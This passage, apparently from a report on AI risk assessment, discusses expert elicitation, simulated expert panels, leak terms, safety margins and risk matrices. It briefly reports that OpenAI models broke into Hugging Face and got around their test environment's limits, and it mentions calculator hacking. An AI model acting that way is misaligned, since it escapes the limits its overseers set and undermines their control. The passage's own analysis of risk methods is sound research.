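Murray and colleagues note that the wider spread for quantities may arise partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas the number of gangs has no similar limit. But this spread affects the total risk whatever its cause. If one expert's estimate of each of the three quantities is three times the other's, their totals differ by a factor of 27. Disagreements about probabilities also compound, but more slowly. If one expert gives each of six steps a 60% chance and the other gives each 80%, their totals differ by a factor of about 5.6.

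The experts agreed least about the number of attacks and the damage, which are also the terms about which a hacking benchmark provides the least information. This makes it harder to rely on experts to fill the gaps left by testing. A better benchmark would mostly improve the estimates on which the experts already agreed most.

The experts' stated ranges are not a reliable guide to who might be wrong. An expert who disagrees with eight colleagues has some reason to be unsure, so experts should give wider ranges when their answers are further from the group's average. For each expert, the team measured the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average, with 1 being a perfect match. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. This doesn't show that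 they were wrong, since the whole group could be. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline and seems to have overlooked that baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability.

Asking experts directly for the total gives a rough check on estimates built up from many factors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts expected cybercrime losses in 2031 to be about 52% higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. Losses reported by the FBI more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion, so the predicted effect of faster AI is smaller than that three-year increase. Respondents in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimated much larger increases for a narrower danger. If the AI capability in question became widely available, their median estimate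 of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple, and expected yearly damage from worms would rise two- to fivefold. That panel was small, and its members disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody can check most of these estimates, but experts have also made some predictions about AI that soon turned out right or wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collected many of these predictions. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

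The institute's summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's answers:

| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
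| The same, but with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them within months of the survey, in a test that the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran in April 2025. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second capability from the survey, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

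This also affects the risk estimates, because the 0.3% came from people who mostly thought the virology result was years away. Based on the median expert's answers, the figure after that result would be 1.5%, five times as high. But an expert who learns that AI has passed the test early could also conclude that the test is less meaningful than it seemed, and lower the 1.5%.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some support to the second reading, since forecasters had expected AI to help the novices much more than it did. People therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with laboratory work. An assessor who corrected for the first error by assuming faster progress would improve the forecasts of test scores but could make the forecasts of harm worse.

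In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. New evidence should bring estimates together, but seeing what others think, as the two groups in the Cybench pilot did, can have the same effect alone. Because respondents saw both, it is hard to tell how much of the agreement came from the trial's results.

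### Equal weights and earned weights

SaferAI gives every expert equal weight, but the result still depends on whether the assessor averages the experts' totals or averages each factor first. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of gangs and the attempts per gang, so attacks will quadruple, and another expects no change. The average of their totals is 2.5 times the baseline. If the assessor averages each factor first, both factors become 1.5 and the total is only 2.25 times the baseline. SaferAI's simulation draws on one expert at a time, so it corresponds to averaging the totals and keeps each expert's estimates together.

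An alternative is to give more weight to experts who have shown that they estimate well. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991, experts also answer "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each question, they give a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Each expert then receives a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the organisers may give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is too low.

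In an invented example, three experts answer ten seed questions and then estimate how many people will use AI to commit invoice fraud. The calibration scores are based on the assumption that the true answers to the seed questions fell about equally often above and below the experts' middle values.

| Expert | True answers inside the range | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight | Estimated fraudsters |
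|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 81% | 1,100 |
| B | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 18% | 1,500 |
| C | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.4% | 4,000 |

The estimate is 2,200 fraudsters with equal weights and about 1,185 with earned weights. In the earlier fraud calculation, each fraudster caused $45,000 of harm a year, so the total annual harm is $99 million with equal weights and $53 million with earned weights. Using the median expert's estimate instead would give 1,500 fraudsters and $68 million.

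Expert C was too sure of some very poor answers, so it seems reasonable to discount the 4,000. But the only person who expected a large increase has now been given very little weight because of ten questions. Weighting experts this way is a good idea if the seed questions test the same kind of judgement as the real one. For AI risk, seed questions could ask experts to estimate past ransomware losses or predict when AI will match virologists. It is less clear that people who do well on these would also be good at predicting how many people will take up a new crime.

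Researchers can test whether earned weights do better than equal weights by calculating the earned weights from some of the seed questions and comparing both methods on the rest. SaferAI's studies can't provide this comparison because the team used its calibration exercises for practice and didn't set weights from them. Lorenz and Fritz applied equal weights to the expert estimates from a study of melting ice sheets by Bamber and colleagues (2019). The median contribution to sea level by 2050 under strong warming was about 120 mm, close to the published figure, which used earned weights. We won't know which figure was more accurate until 2050. For a small AI panel, it seems best to report both results and treat a large difference between them as part of the uncertainty.

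### Language models as simulated experts

Because experts are scarce, SaferAI used language models for the other eight cyber scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Before relying on such estimates, Murray and colleagues ran four tests:

- The simulated experts could tell from descriptions which Cybench tasks were harder.
- They predicted more help for attackers from an AI that could solve harder tasks.
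- Their estimates moved in the right direction when the attacker became more skilled or the defences stronger.
- Their estimates and reasons resembled those of one of the two human groups in the pilot.

These tests can identify a useless estimator, but passing them doesn't show that an estimator's numbers are right. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human experts but much lower quantities. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another and sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI, which was inconsistent with the instruction that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could. A second round of estimates didn't help, so the team used only one round.

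Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They removed one AI system's score from a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of these experts to predict it from the other scores. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the predictions had almost no value, so the panels were using knowledge about the systems as well as patterns in the numbers. Across the models and benchmarks tested, the panels' predicted ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

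When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, their language-model panels also agreed with the human experts on most probabilities and differed on the number of gangs and attempts. But Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases than the humans for the more capable AIs. The lower quantities in SaferAI's study are therefore not a fixed bias of language models that an assessor could correct by multiplying by a constant. The pilot also suggests this, since SaferAI's simulated experts sided with the more cautious kind of expert, whereas GPT-5.1 came close to Group A and Claude Opus 4.1 went higher still.

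In one case, Lorenz and Fritz traced a low estimate to the wording of the question. The information sheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. A similar misunderstanding might explain part of the gap in SaferAI's study, which used a different model.

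Five simulated experts also provide less variety than five people. In the first round, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panel discussion, the difference between characters fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. An assessor who looked only at one model's final answers would miss most of the disagreement. Running the panel on several models and keeping the first-round answers gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

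A more basic difficulty is that SaferAI used language models to assess how dangerous language models are. The models ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, wrote the experts' profiles and estimated how much AI would help attackers. If they share an error about what AI can do, it could affect all three steps without causing visible disagreement. Their training data also has a cutoff, September 2024 for GPT-5.1, so their estimates may be based on AI as it was two years ago. SaferAI had one human expert check all the simulated uplift estimates for implausible values. This can catch obvious errors, but a reviewer who sees a finished number may be drawn towards it, a problem the team acknowledges for its baseline reviews.

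Comparing simulated panels with human experts only partly solves the problem, since nobody has verified the humans' answers about gangs and damage either. Simulated panels are still useful because they are inexpensive. An assessor can run one before a human study to find ambiguous questions, as in the ransom case, and then use the experts' limited time for the quantities, where neither people nor models agree.

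## Allowing for causes that the model leaves out

Assessors can ask experts only about the routes and factors already in their risk model. Any other route counts as zero in the total, however good the experts' estimates are. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore produce lower bounds on risk, since they cover only some of the scenarios that could lead to harm.

A lower bound is enough for some decisions. If the modelled routes alone cause more harm than a developer is willing to accept, adding the missing ones can't make the release acceptable. A lower bound can also help with ranking safeguards or finding the most important routes. But it can't show that a release is safe enough. If the developer in the invoice fraud example would accept $100 million of expected harm a year, a modelled total of $54 million doesn't show that the harm is within that limit, because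 the missing routes might add $10 million or $100 million. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider upper bounds or worst-case estimates essential for setting thresholds and giving safety assurances.

Calling a total a lower bound also assumes that the estimates for the listed routes aren't too high. SaferAI's cautious assumptions about attackers and defenders raise its totals. Its models could therefore overstate the harm from the attacks they cover while leaving out others, and nobody knows which error is larger.

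Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing scenarios favoured attacks that have been common in the past. Experts told them that AI might lead to new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI worm. The team thought the bias might be justified for a 12-month forecast, since new kinds of attack would probably make up only a small part of the risk. All the attackers in SaferAI's nine scenarios are human, but about seven months after the paper came out, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. This shows that new kinds of attack can arrive within a year, though one incident doesn't show that they are a large share of the risk.

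According to Jackson and colleagues, no objective criteria exist for whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established catalogues of attacks. For scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, there are no past cases to work from.

### Screening out small omissions

The risk model of a nuclear plant also has gaps. It may not cover accidents during a shutdown, for example. Drouin and colleagues describe what a plant operator should do if such a gap might affect a decision:

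1. The analysts check whether the missing item could matter at all. An avalanche can't hit a plant in the middle of a desert, and a change to the rules for running a reactor at power doesn't affect accidents during a shutdown.
2. If the item could matter, they estimate its contribution cautiously. They can start with a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome at the highest credible frequency, and move to more realistic assumptions if the result is too high to dismiss the item.
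3. If they still can't dismiss it, they compare the cautious estimate with the regulator's limit. The closer the modelled risk already is to the limit, the more convincing their argument has to be.
4. If the item could change the decision, they add it to the model or narrow the proposal. An operator whose model doesn't cover fires could restrict a planned change to equipment that plays no part in dealing with fires. If the regulator has approved no standard for modelling the item, the operator may submit the cautious estimate instead.

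For fires, a bounding analysis might assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that nobody puts it out. One rule in the guidance lets analysts leave out an accident sequence that contributes less than 1% of the estimated frequency of core damage from its type of hazard. Everything they leave out must also total less than 5%. Without the second limit, analysts could split a large omission into many small ones that are each below 1%.

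A supposed bound can be wrong. An analysis of pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches isn't a bound, because a smaller or larger break could be worse. Analysts who dismiss an extreme flood because it is rare must check that smaller, more frequent floods don't matter either. If they dismiss tornadoes because a barrier protects the plant from flying debris, their reasoning may not hold while workers have temporarily moved the barrier.

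### What a bound would need for AI

Suppose the assessors in the fraud example left out criminals who phone a finance department using a cloned voice. Under the 1% rule, they could ignore this route only if it added less than $540,000 a year, or at most ten successful frauds at $50,000 each. In a bounding analysis, they would assume that all 1,200 fraudsters use the route, make 30 attempts each and always succeed, which comes to $1.8 billion. The true figure could be below $540,000, but this bound is too high to show it.

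Bounds are more useful when something limits the harm. Suppose ten companies try out an assistant that can pay invoices, and their banks stop it from paying out more than $2,000 a day per company. Together, the companies can't lose more than $7.3 million a year through the assistant's payments, even if an attacker deceives it or takes it over. Unlike the nuclear procedure, this bound also covers causes that nobody has thought of. It doesn't cover other harms, such as leaked customer data.

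A defensible bound for AI would therefore need a limit on the harm from each event, a limit on the number of events, and evidence that both will hold while the model is in use. Banks can enforce the limit on harm per event. A developer can enforce the limit on the number of events if only ten checked companies use the model, but not if it publishes the weights, because it then can't count or restrict users. The evidence is hardest to provide when the model might get around a limit on its own, as OpenAI's models did with their test environment.

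Experts would also have to agree on what is credible. Drouin and colleagues define a credible outcome as one that the relevant experts could believe and that has a sound technical basis. Two panels could easily disagree about the worst credible case, as the two groups in SaferAI's Cybench pilot did about malware.

Another weakness of the 1% rule is that it measures an omission against the model's own total, so assessors who overestimate the listed routes can leave out more of the others. If their estimate in the fraud example were twice as high, they could ignore a route that causes up to $1.08 million of harm.

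If no bound works, the developer can still restrict the release, as in the fourth step of the nuclear procedure. Releasing the model without speech would close the cloned-voice route, at least until somebody connects the model to a separate speech program.

### Adding a leak term

Assessors can also give the unlisted causes a probability of their own. Statisticians call this a leak term. Suppose criminals have two modelled ways of breaking into a company, with a 10% and a 5% chance of success in a given year. If the two are independent, the OR formula gives a 14.5% chance that at least one succeeds. A 3% leak enters the formula like a third route:

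1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.03) = 17.1%

Murray and colleagues note that a model would normally include a leak term to cover the causes it leaves out. They set this term to zero for simplicity, though they don't claim to have listed every path to success. Zero is still an estimate of the leak, and it is almost certainly too low.

A leak matters most when the modelled probability is small. In SaferAI's ransomware chain, all six steps succeed about 3.3% of the time. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the gang gets its money in a way the chain leaves out, for instance by threatening to publish stolen files without locking any. The total rises to 4.2%, a relative increase of almost 30%. The same leak would raise a modelled probability of 14.5% only to 15.4%.

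A leak also limits how much credit a safeguard can get:

| | No leak | 3% leak |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| Both modelled routes half as likely to succeed | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| Both modelled routes blocked | 0% | 3% |

The last column assumes that the safeguards have no effect on unlisted routes. This is reasonable for a filter against one type of attack but too pessimistic for a general measure such as checking users' identities.

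To estimate marginal risk, assessors need a separate leak for the world without AI. Suppose the two modelled routes would succeed 6% and 3% of the time without AI, for a total of 8.8%, and AI adds 5.7 percentage points. With a 3% leak in both worlds, the totals become 11.6% and 17.1%, and AI adds only 5.5 points. Using the same leak in both worlds assumes that AI makes none of the unknown causes more likely. If the leak is 1% without AI and 3% with it, AI adds 7.3 points. Assessors can't estimate this rise in the leak from records that predate the release, so they need another source for it.

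Nuclear analysts use a similar minimum for combinations of human errors. If three errors each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, multiplying them gives 1 in a billion. Drouin and colleagues suggest not going below 1 in 100,000 for the combination without a detailed justification, because the errors may have a common cause that the model doesn't include, such as an operator falling ill. An AI assessor could set a similar minimum for the chance that several safeguards all fail, but would have little experience to base it on.

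### Working back from the total

An assessor who has an estimate of the total risk can calculate the leak instead of guessing it. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose this for spaceflight, where analysts estimate the probability of losing a crew. They call the probability of failure from known causes P_K, from unknown causes P_U, and from any cause P_T. If known and unknown causes are independent, the OR formula gives:

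P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U

Solving for the unknown causes gives:

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

The completeness factor is P_K / P_T, the share of the total risk that the model has found.

The estimate of the total comes from experience with similar systems. Even the most reliable launch vehicles have failed about once in 200 launches. Everett and Dezfuli therefore think it reasonable to doubt that a new design will do better than, say, 1 in 500. If a risk model of a new rocket gave a failure probability of 1 in 2,000 (an invented figure), its completeness factor would probably be 25% at most.

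In Everett and Dezfuli's example, the known causes have a mean probability of 10% and the total has a mean of 30%, so an analyst who reported only the known causes would miss most of the risk. Putting these means into the formula gives 22% for the unknown causes. But both inputs are uncertain, so Everett and Dezfuli use probability distributions, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for the known causes and 10 for the total. Their simulation gives the unknown causes a mean of 23% and a standard deviation of 7 points.

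This calculation assumes total correlation, which means that if the probability from known causes is at the high end of its range, the probability from unknown causes is too. That would make sense if the quality of safety management was the main source of uncertainty about both. If the unknown causes are unrelated to the known ones, the two probabilities could vary independently, and the calculation would be much harder.

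The model's result should also affect the estimate of the total risk. If the experts believed the total was 5% and the model gave 10% for known causes alone, at least one figure would have to change. Everett and Dezfuli update the experts' estimate using a distribution for the completeness factor, with a mean of 30% in the example. The method therefore needs two judgements, one about the total risk and one about how thorough the analysis was.

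### What the Space Shuttle showed

The best evidence for low completeness comes from the Space Shuttle. Everett and Dezfuli reproduce a comparison from a NASA handbook showing that, early in the programme, the risk model covered only a small fraction of the risk that was eventually discovered. In the *Challenger* accident, hot gas leaked past a seal and struck the external fuel tank, which ruptured. On *Columbia*, insulating foam from the tank punctured the wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. In both accidents, one part damaged another in a way the designers had not intended. The scenarios missing from such models typically involve interactions like these or organisational problems.

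This example covers only one vehicle, and analysts could calculate what the early model had missed only after years of flights and two disasters. It is a good reason to expect low completeness for a new technology, but it doesn't provide a figure for AI.

Successful flights are informative too, because they make a large unknown cause less likely. They hardly change the result of a standard risk model, which has no term for unknown causes. A year without a serious accident would be similar evidence about an AI system, but it would count for less once the developer changed the model or gave it new tools, because either could introduce new causes.

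### Where an estimate of the total could come from for AI

For ordinary crime, an assessor can use loss statistics to look for causes the model leaves out, since victims may report a loss however the criminal caused it. If SaferAI modelled every common type of cybercrime, it could compare its total estimated losses with those reported to the FBI. A gap could mean that scenarios were missing or that the estimates for the modelled ones were wrong. Last year's statistics also leave out unreported losses and cover crimes committed with last year's AI.

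There are no such records for an AI catastrophe, so the total has to come from judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the problem to the *Challenger* launch. The engineers who warned against launching also had no large statistical trials to draw on, so the paper argues that AI differs only in degree. It says risk managers often have to use imprecise, disputed probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgements, and that they have no alternative when they have to choose.

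This defends using a rough estimate, but the completeness factor also requires the estimate to be partly independent of the model. If the experts get their total by adding up the same scenarios, the model will look nearly complete however much it has missed. Everett and Dezfuli can rely on the fact that most engineered systems resemble earlier ones. AI experts have less precedent to draw on, and AI matched the virologists years before most forecasters expected.

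Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic. An assessor could use this figure as the total because it covers every route. The earlier epidemic calculation, which used invented inputs, gave 1 in 10,000 for attackers with scientific training, or about 3% of that total. The other 97% might come from laboratory accidents or states, but the experts could also have overestimated the total, or the 1 in 10,000 could be too low. The formula gives a value for the unknown causes whichever explanation is right, so an assessor can't use that value to choose between them.

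### Coverage in the fraud example

Completeness is easier to apply to expected losses than to probabilities, because losses simply add up:

total harm = modelled harm / share of harm that the modelled routes cover

Suppose the assessors look at recent fraud cases and conclude that the listed routes account for 40% to 80% of losses. The range is wide because many victims never report a fraud. Dividing the modelled $54 million by these shares gives total losses of $67.5 million if the routes account for 80% and $135 million if they account for 40%. For a developer with a limit of $100 million, the decision depends on whether the routes account for more than 54% of losses.

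Murray and colleagues suggest converting an overall limit into a limit for the modelled scenarios. Here, the overall limit of $100 million would become $40 million to $80 million. The modelled harm falls within that range, so the assessors would need a better estimate of coverage before they could say whether the release is acceptable.

The harm that AI adds is even less certain, because coverage may differ with and without AI. The modelled routes caused $20 million of harm without AI.

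| Coverage without AI | Coverage with AI | Total without AI | Total with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | $25 million | $67.5 million | $42.5 million |
| 40% | 40% | $50 million | $135 million | $85 million |
| 80% | 40% | $25 million | $135 million | $110 million |
| 40% | 80% | $50 million | $67.5 million | $17.5 million |

The modelled increase was $34 million. In the third row, AI opens up new kinds of fraud that the risk model doesn't list, while in the fourth it mostly helps with the listed ones. Past cases can inform only the first column. The assessors have to fill in the second by judging whether the AI will change how people commit fraud. The third row seems the most important to rule out.

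### When the argument itself is wrong

The corrections so far have assumed that the rest of the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that an expert's estimate is the probability of a disaster given that the expert's argument is correct. The argument might rest on a false theory, model the problem badly or contain an arithmetic mistake. If one of these flaws is much more likely than the disaster appears to be, the estimate is suspect.

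The full risk has two parts:

risk = P(argument sound) × risk if sound + P(argument flawed) × risk if flawed

Suppose an assessor calculates a risk of one in a million (10⁻⁶). Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 100 if it is. The total risk is then 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. This is about 11 times the calculated risk, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If more detailed work lowered the calculated risk to one in a billion, the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

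The paper's test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. In the journal version, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) conclude that the risks are larger than the official estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no figure for the odds of such a disaster, but that one physicist, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Even if the chance of a flawed argument were one in a million, and the risk given a flaw only one in a billion, the total would be 10⁻¹⁵, which is tiny but at least 10²⁵ times Mangano's figure.

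In AI, the problem arises mainly when assessors argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill. Suppose they put the yearly risk of a disaster at 1 in 100,000 because the model failed every test of that skill. They see a 2% chance that the tests failed to bring the skill out, and think the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the model did have it. The total is then about 3 in 100,000, or three times the first estimate. Further tests with the same weakness wouldn't help much. Assessors would do better to add an argument with different assumptions, because both arguments would then have to fail. For example, they might have evidence that the model's users can't get the necessary materials.

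The correction depends on two guesses, the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is. The second is particularly hard to estimate. A flawed safety argument doesn't make a disaster likely, because the assessor may have made a mistake in proving that something harmless is harmless. In the first example, if the risk given a flaw were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the total would be only 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, hardly more than the original estimate. The correction also matters little for large risks. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can add at most 0.1 percentage points to an estimate of 10%.

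Allowing for causes that the model leaves out can also prove too much, because somebody can always imagine a flaw that leads to catastrophe. If a tiny probability of enormous harm is enough to stop a project, it may stop almost every project. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the objection isn't really relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI as a whole, but not for a single release whose calculated risk is one in a million. For such a release, the assessors should at least describe a specific way the argument behind that figure could be wrong, such as the under-elicitation above.

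### Fixed safety margins

If assessors can't estimate what is missing, they can apply a fixed margin. Drouin and colleagues leave unknown causes to safety margins and similar methods because nobody can screen or bound a cause they don't know about. Assessors still have to decide how large the margin should be.

To allow for differences in sensitivity that they haven't measured, toxicologists usually take the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals and divide it by 100 to get a dose they consider safe for people. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. Regulators relied largely on judgement when they adopted these factors in the 1950s. Researchers later compared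 how different species and different people absorb and react to the same substances, and found the factors reasonable for many substances but not all.

AI has only the beginnings of such a basis. A tenfold margin would easily have covered the median error in OpenAI's deployment simulations, but not the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Those simulations also predicted misbehaviour rather than harm. Hacking benchmarks don't measure harm either, unlike animal tests, which measure it in another species. To justify a factor for harm, researchers would need many releases for which someone had estimated the harm in advance and then measured it.

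The size of a margin also has to match what the margin is meant to cover. Multiplying the $54 million in the fraud example by ten gives $540 million, which is equivalent to assuming that the modelled routes cover only 10% of losses. A factor of ten would be far too cautious if they cover 40% to 80%, but it could be too low for a new kind of misuse with no past cases. Combining several such factors makes the result even harder to interpret, as the next section discusses.

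A fixed factor can also discourage thorough work. Suppose the true total harm is $135 million and the assessors double their coverage from 40% to 80% by finding more routes. Their modelled harm rises from $54 million to $108 million. With a tenfold margin, the reported figure rises from $540 million to $1.08 billion, so the release looks twice as dangerous because the assessors understand it better. Avoiding this would require shrinking the margin as coverage improves, so the assessors would still need to estimate coverage.

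## Weighting and combining factors that have no measurement

Once assessors have values for the unmeasured factors, they have to combine them with the test results. When they talk about a factor's weight, they may mean either a trade-off or an effect size. In a weighted score, a weight is a trade-off, or how much of one thing people would give up to get more of another. This is a preference, so people can reasonably disagree about it. In a causal calculation, such as the one for invoice fraud, each factor instead has an effect size, which is a factual claim, and so can be wrong, about how much the harm changes when the factor changes.

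### Trade-offs and effect sizes

The UK government uses weighted scores to help draw up shortlists of policy options. Its guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives an example in which a group scores four options from 0 to 100 on four criteria. With weights of 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, Option A gets 85 points and Option C gets 78.5. If the group changes the weights to 20%, 60%, 10% and 10%, A gets 82.5 and C gets 83, so C comes first although neither option has changed.

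The guidance warns against setting weights by importance alone. Safety matters a lot to people buying a family car, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it doesn't help them choose. The group therefore sets "swing weights" by judging how much the difference between the best and worst options on each factor matters.

A swing weight depends on how much a factor varies across the options being compared, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of how much the factor contributes to risk. If a developer compares three ways of releasing the same model, the model's hacking ability is the same in all three, so its swing weight should be zero. That ability could still be the most important factor in the expected harm, and an assessor who used that zero to calculate expected harm would leave it out.

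A weighted score creates a different problem for causal factors, because it adds factors that the calculation would multiply. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) points out that a good result on one criterion can make up for a poor result on another. This makes sense when choosing a car, but not when assessing an attack in which every step has to succeed. Suppose assessors rate two misuse routes from 0 to 10 on the model's ability and on attackers' access to that ability. The first route gets 10 for ability and 0 for access, because nobody outside the company can use the feature it depends on. The second gets 4 for both. The first route has the higher average, 5 against 4, even though attackers can't use it.

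The guide suggests setting a minimum for each criterion to eliminate options before scoring. A minimum for access would remove the first route, but it wouldn't help with less extreme cases. For example, a route with scores of 9 for ability and 1 for access also averages 5, but its product is 9, compared with 16 for the second route.

The criteria in a weighted score also shouldn't influence one another, but risk factors often do. For example, a more capable model may attract more attackers. Weighted scores are therefore better for comparing whole releases, where estimated harm is one criterion alongside the benefits, than for estimating the harm itself.

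### Adding ratings

Many organisations rate the likelihood and the damage of each risk from 1 to 5 and add the two ratings. These ratings are ordinal, which means they rank risks but don't measure how far apart they are. In the invented example below, a likelihood rating of 2 means 1% to 10%, and a rating of 5 means over 90%. A damage rating of 2 means $100,000 to $1 million, and each point up the scale multiplies that range by ten.

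| | Likelihood in a year | Damage | Ratings | Sum | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small frauds against a retailer | 95% | $500,000 | 5 and 2 | 7 | $475,000 |
| Break-in at a bank | 5% | $50 million | 2 and 4 | 6 | $2.5 million |

The bank's risk has the lower score but is more than five times as large as the retailer's. Multiplying the ratings gives 10 for the retailer and 8 for the bank, which is the same wrong order. The order is wrong because the retailer's three extra points for likelihood represent a 19-fold difference, while the bank's two extra points for damage represent a 100-fold difference.

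Adding ratings works better if each point on either scale multiplies likelihood or severity by the same factor, because adding the ratings is then like adding logarithms. Wisakanto and colleagues use likelihood and severity bands that span orders of magnitude, which should avoid the worst errors. But even with tenfold steps throughout, two risks with identical ratings can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. For example, a 1% chance of losing $1 million could get the same ratings as a nearly 10% chance of losing nearly $10 million, but the expected loss is $10,000 for the first and nearly $1 million for the second.

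### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and damage along the other, and each cell has a colour or a label such as "medium". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argues that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can also rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

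His simplest case is a matrix with four cells. Risks with low likelihood and low damage are "low", those with high likelihood and high damage are "high", and the other two cells are "medium". Suppose the dividing lines are at a 50% likelihood and $500,000 of damage, and the more damaging events are rarer, so that likelihood = 0.75 − damage in millions of dollars. A 5% chance of losing $700,000 is then a medium risk, with an expected cost of $35,000. A 35% chance of losing $400,000 is a low risk, although its expected cost is $140,000. Every medium risk that fits this formula has a lower expected cost than every low one, so the matrix ranks every pair of a medium and a low risk in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

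The reversal depends on a negative correlation between likelihood and damage. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this correlation in many real applications, because people have worked hardest to prevent the most serious events. A negative correlation also seems likely for AI misuse, where petty fraud is common and nobody has yet seen a catastrophe.

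To find out how much this matters in practice, the researchers built a matrix for 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The correlation was strongly negative (−0.81), but the matrix still put the observed risks in the right order. They found a reversal only after adding four artificial data points to fill a gap in the records, but the "low" category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They conclude that a matrix can inform a decision but shouldn't determine it. Twelve infections are too few to show that reversals are rare, and the severity values were judgements.

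Better colouring brings only limited improvement. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's proof about three-colour risk matrices. Cox starts from three modest requirements, mainly that every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. Only one colouring of a nine-cell matrix meets all three: green for the left column and bottom row, red for the top right corner, and yellow for the other three cells.

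Even this matrix can rate a larger risk green and a smaller one yellow. If both scales run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, a risk with a likelihood of 0.3 and damage of 1 is green, and one with 0.35 for both is yellow. Multiplying likelihood by damage gives 0.3 for the green risk and about 0.12 for the yellow one. Risks of equal size lie along a curve, and no arrangement of rectangular cells can follow it.

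Matrices also have no rule for adding risks. Vatanpour and colleagues cite an international standard that lists this as a limitation of matrices, since no particular number of low risks makes a medium one. If a release has twenty misuse routes, each rated low and adding $6 million of expected harm, the report would show twenty green cells even though the expected harm totals $120 million.

### Factors that move together

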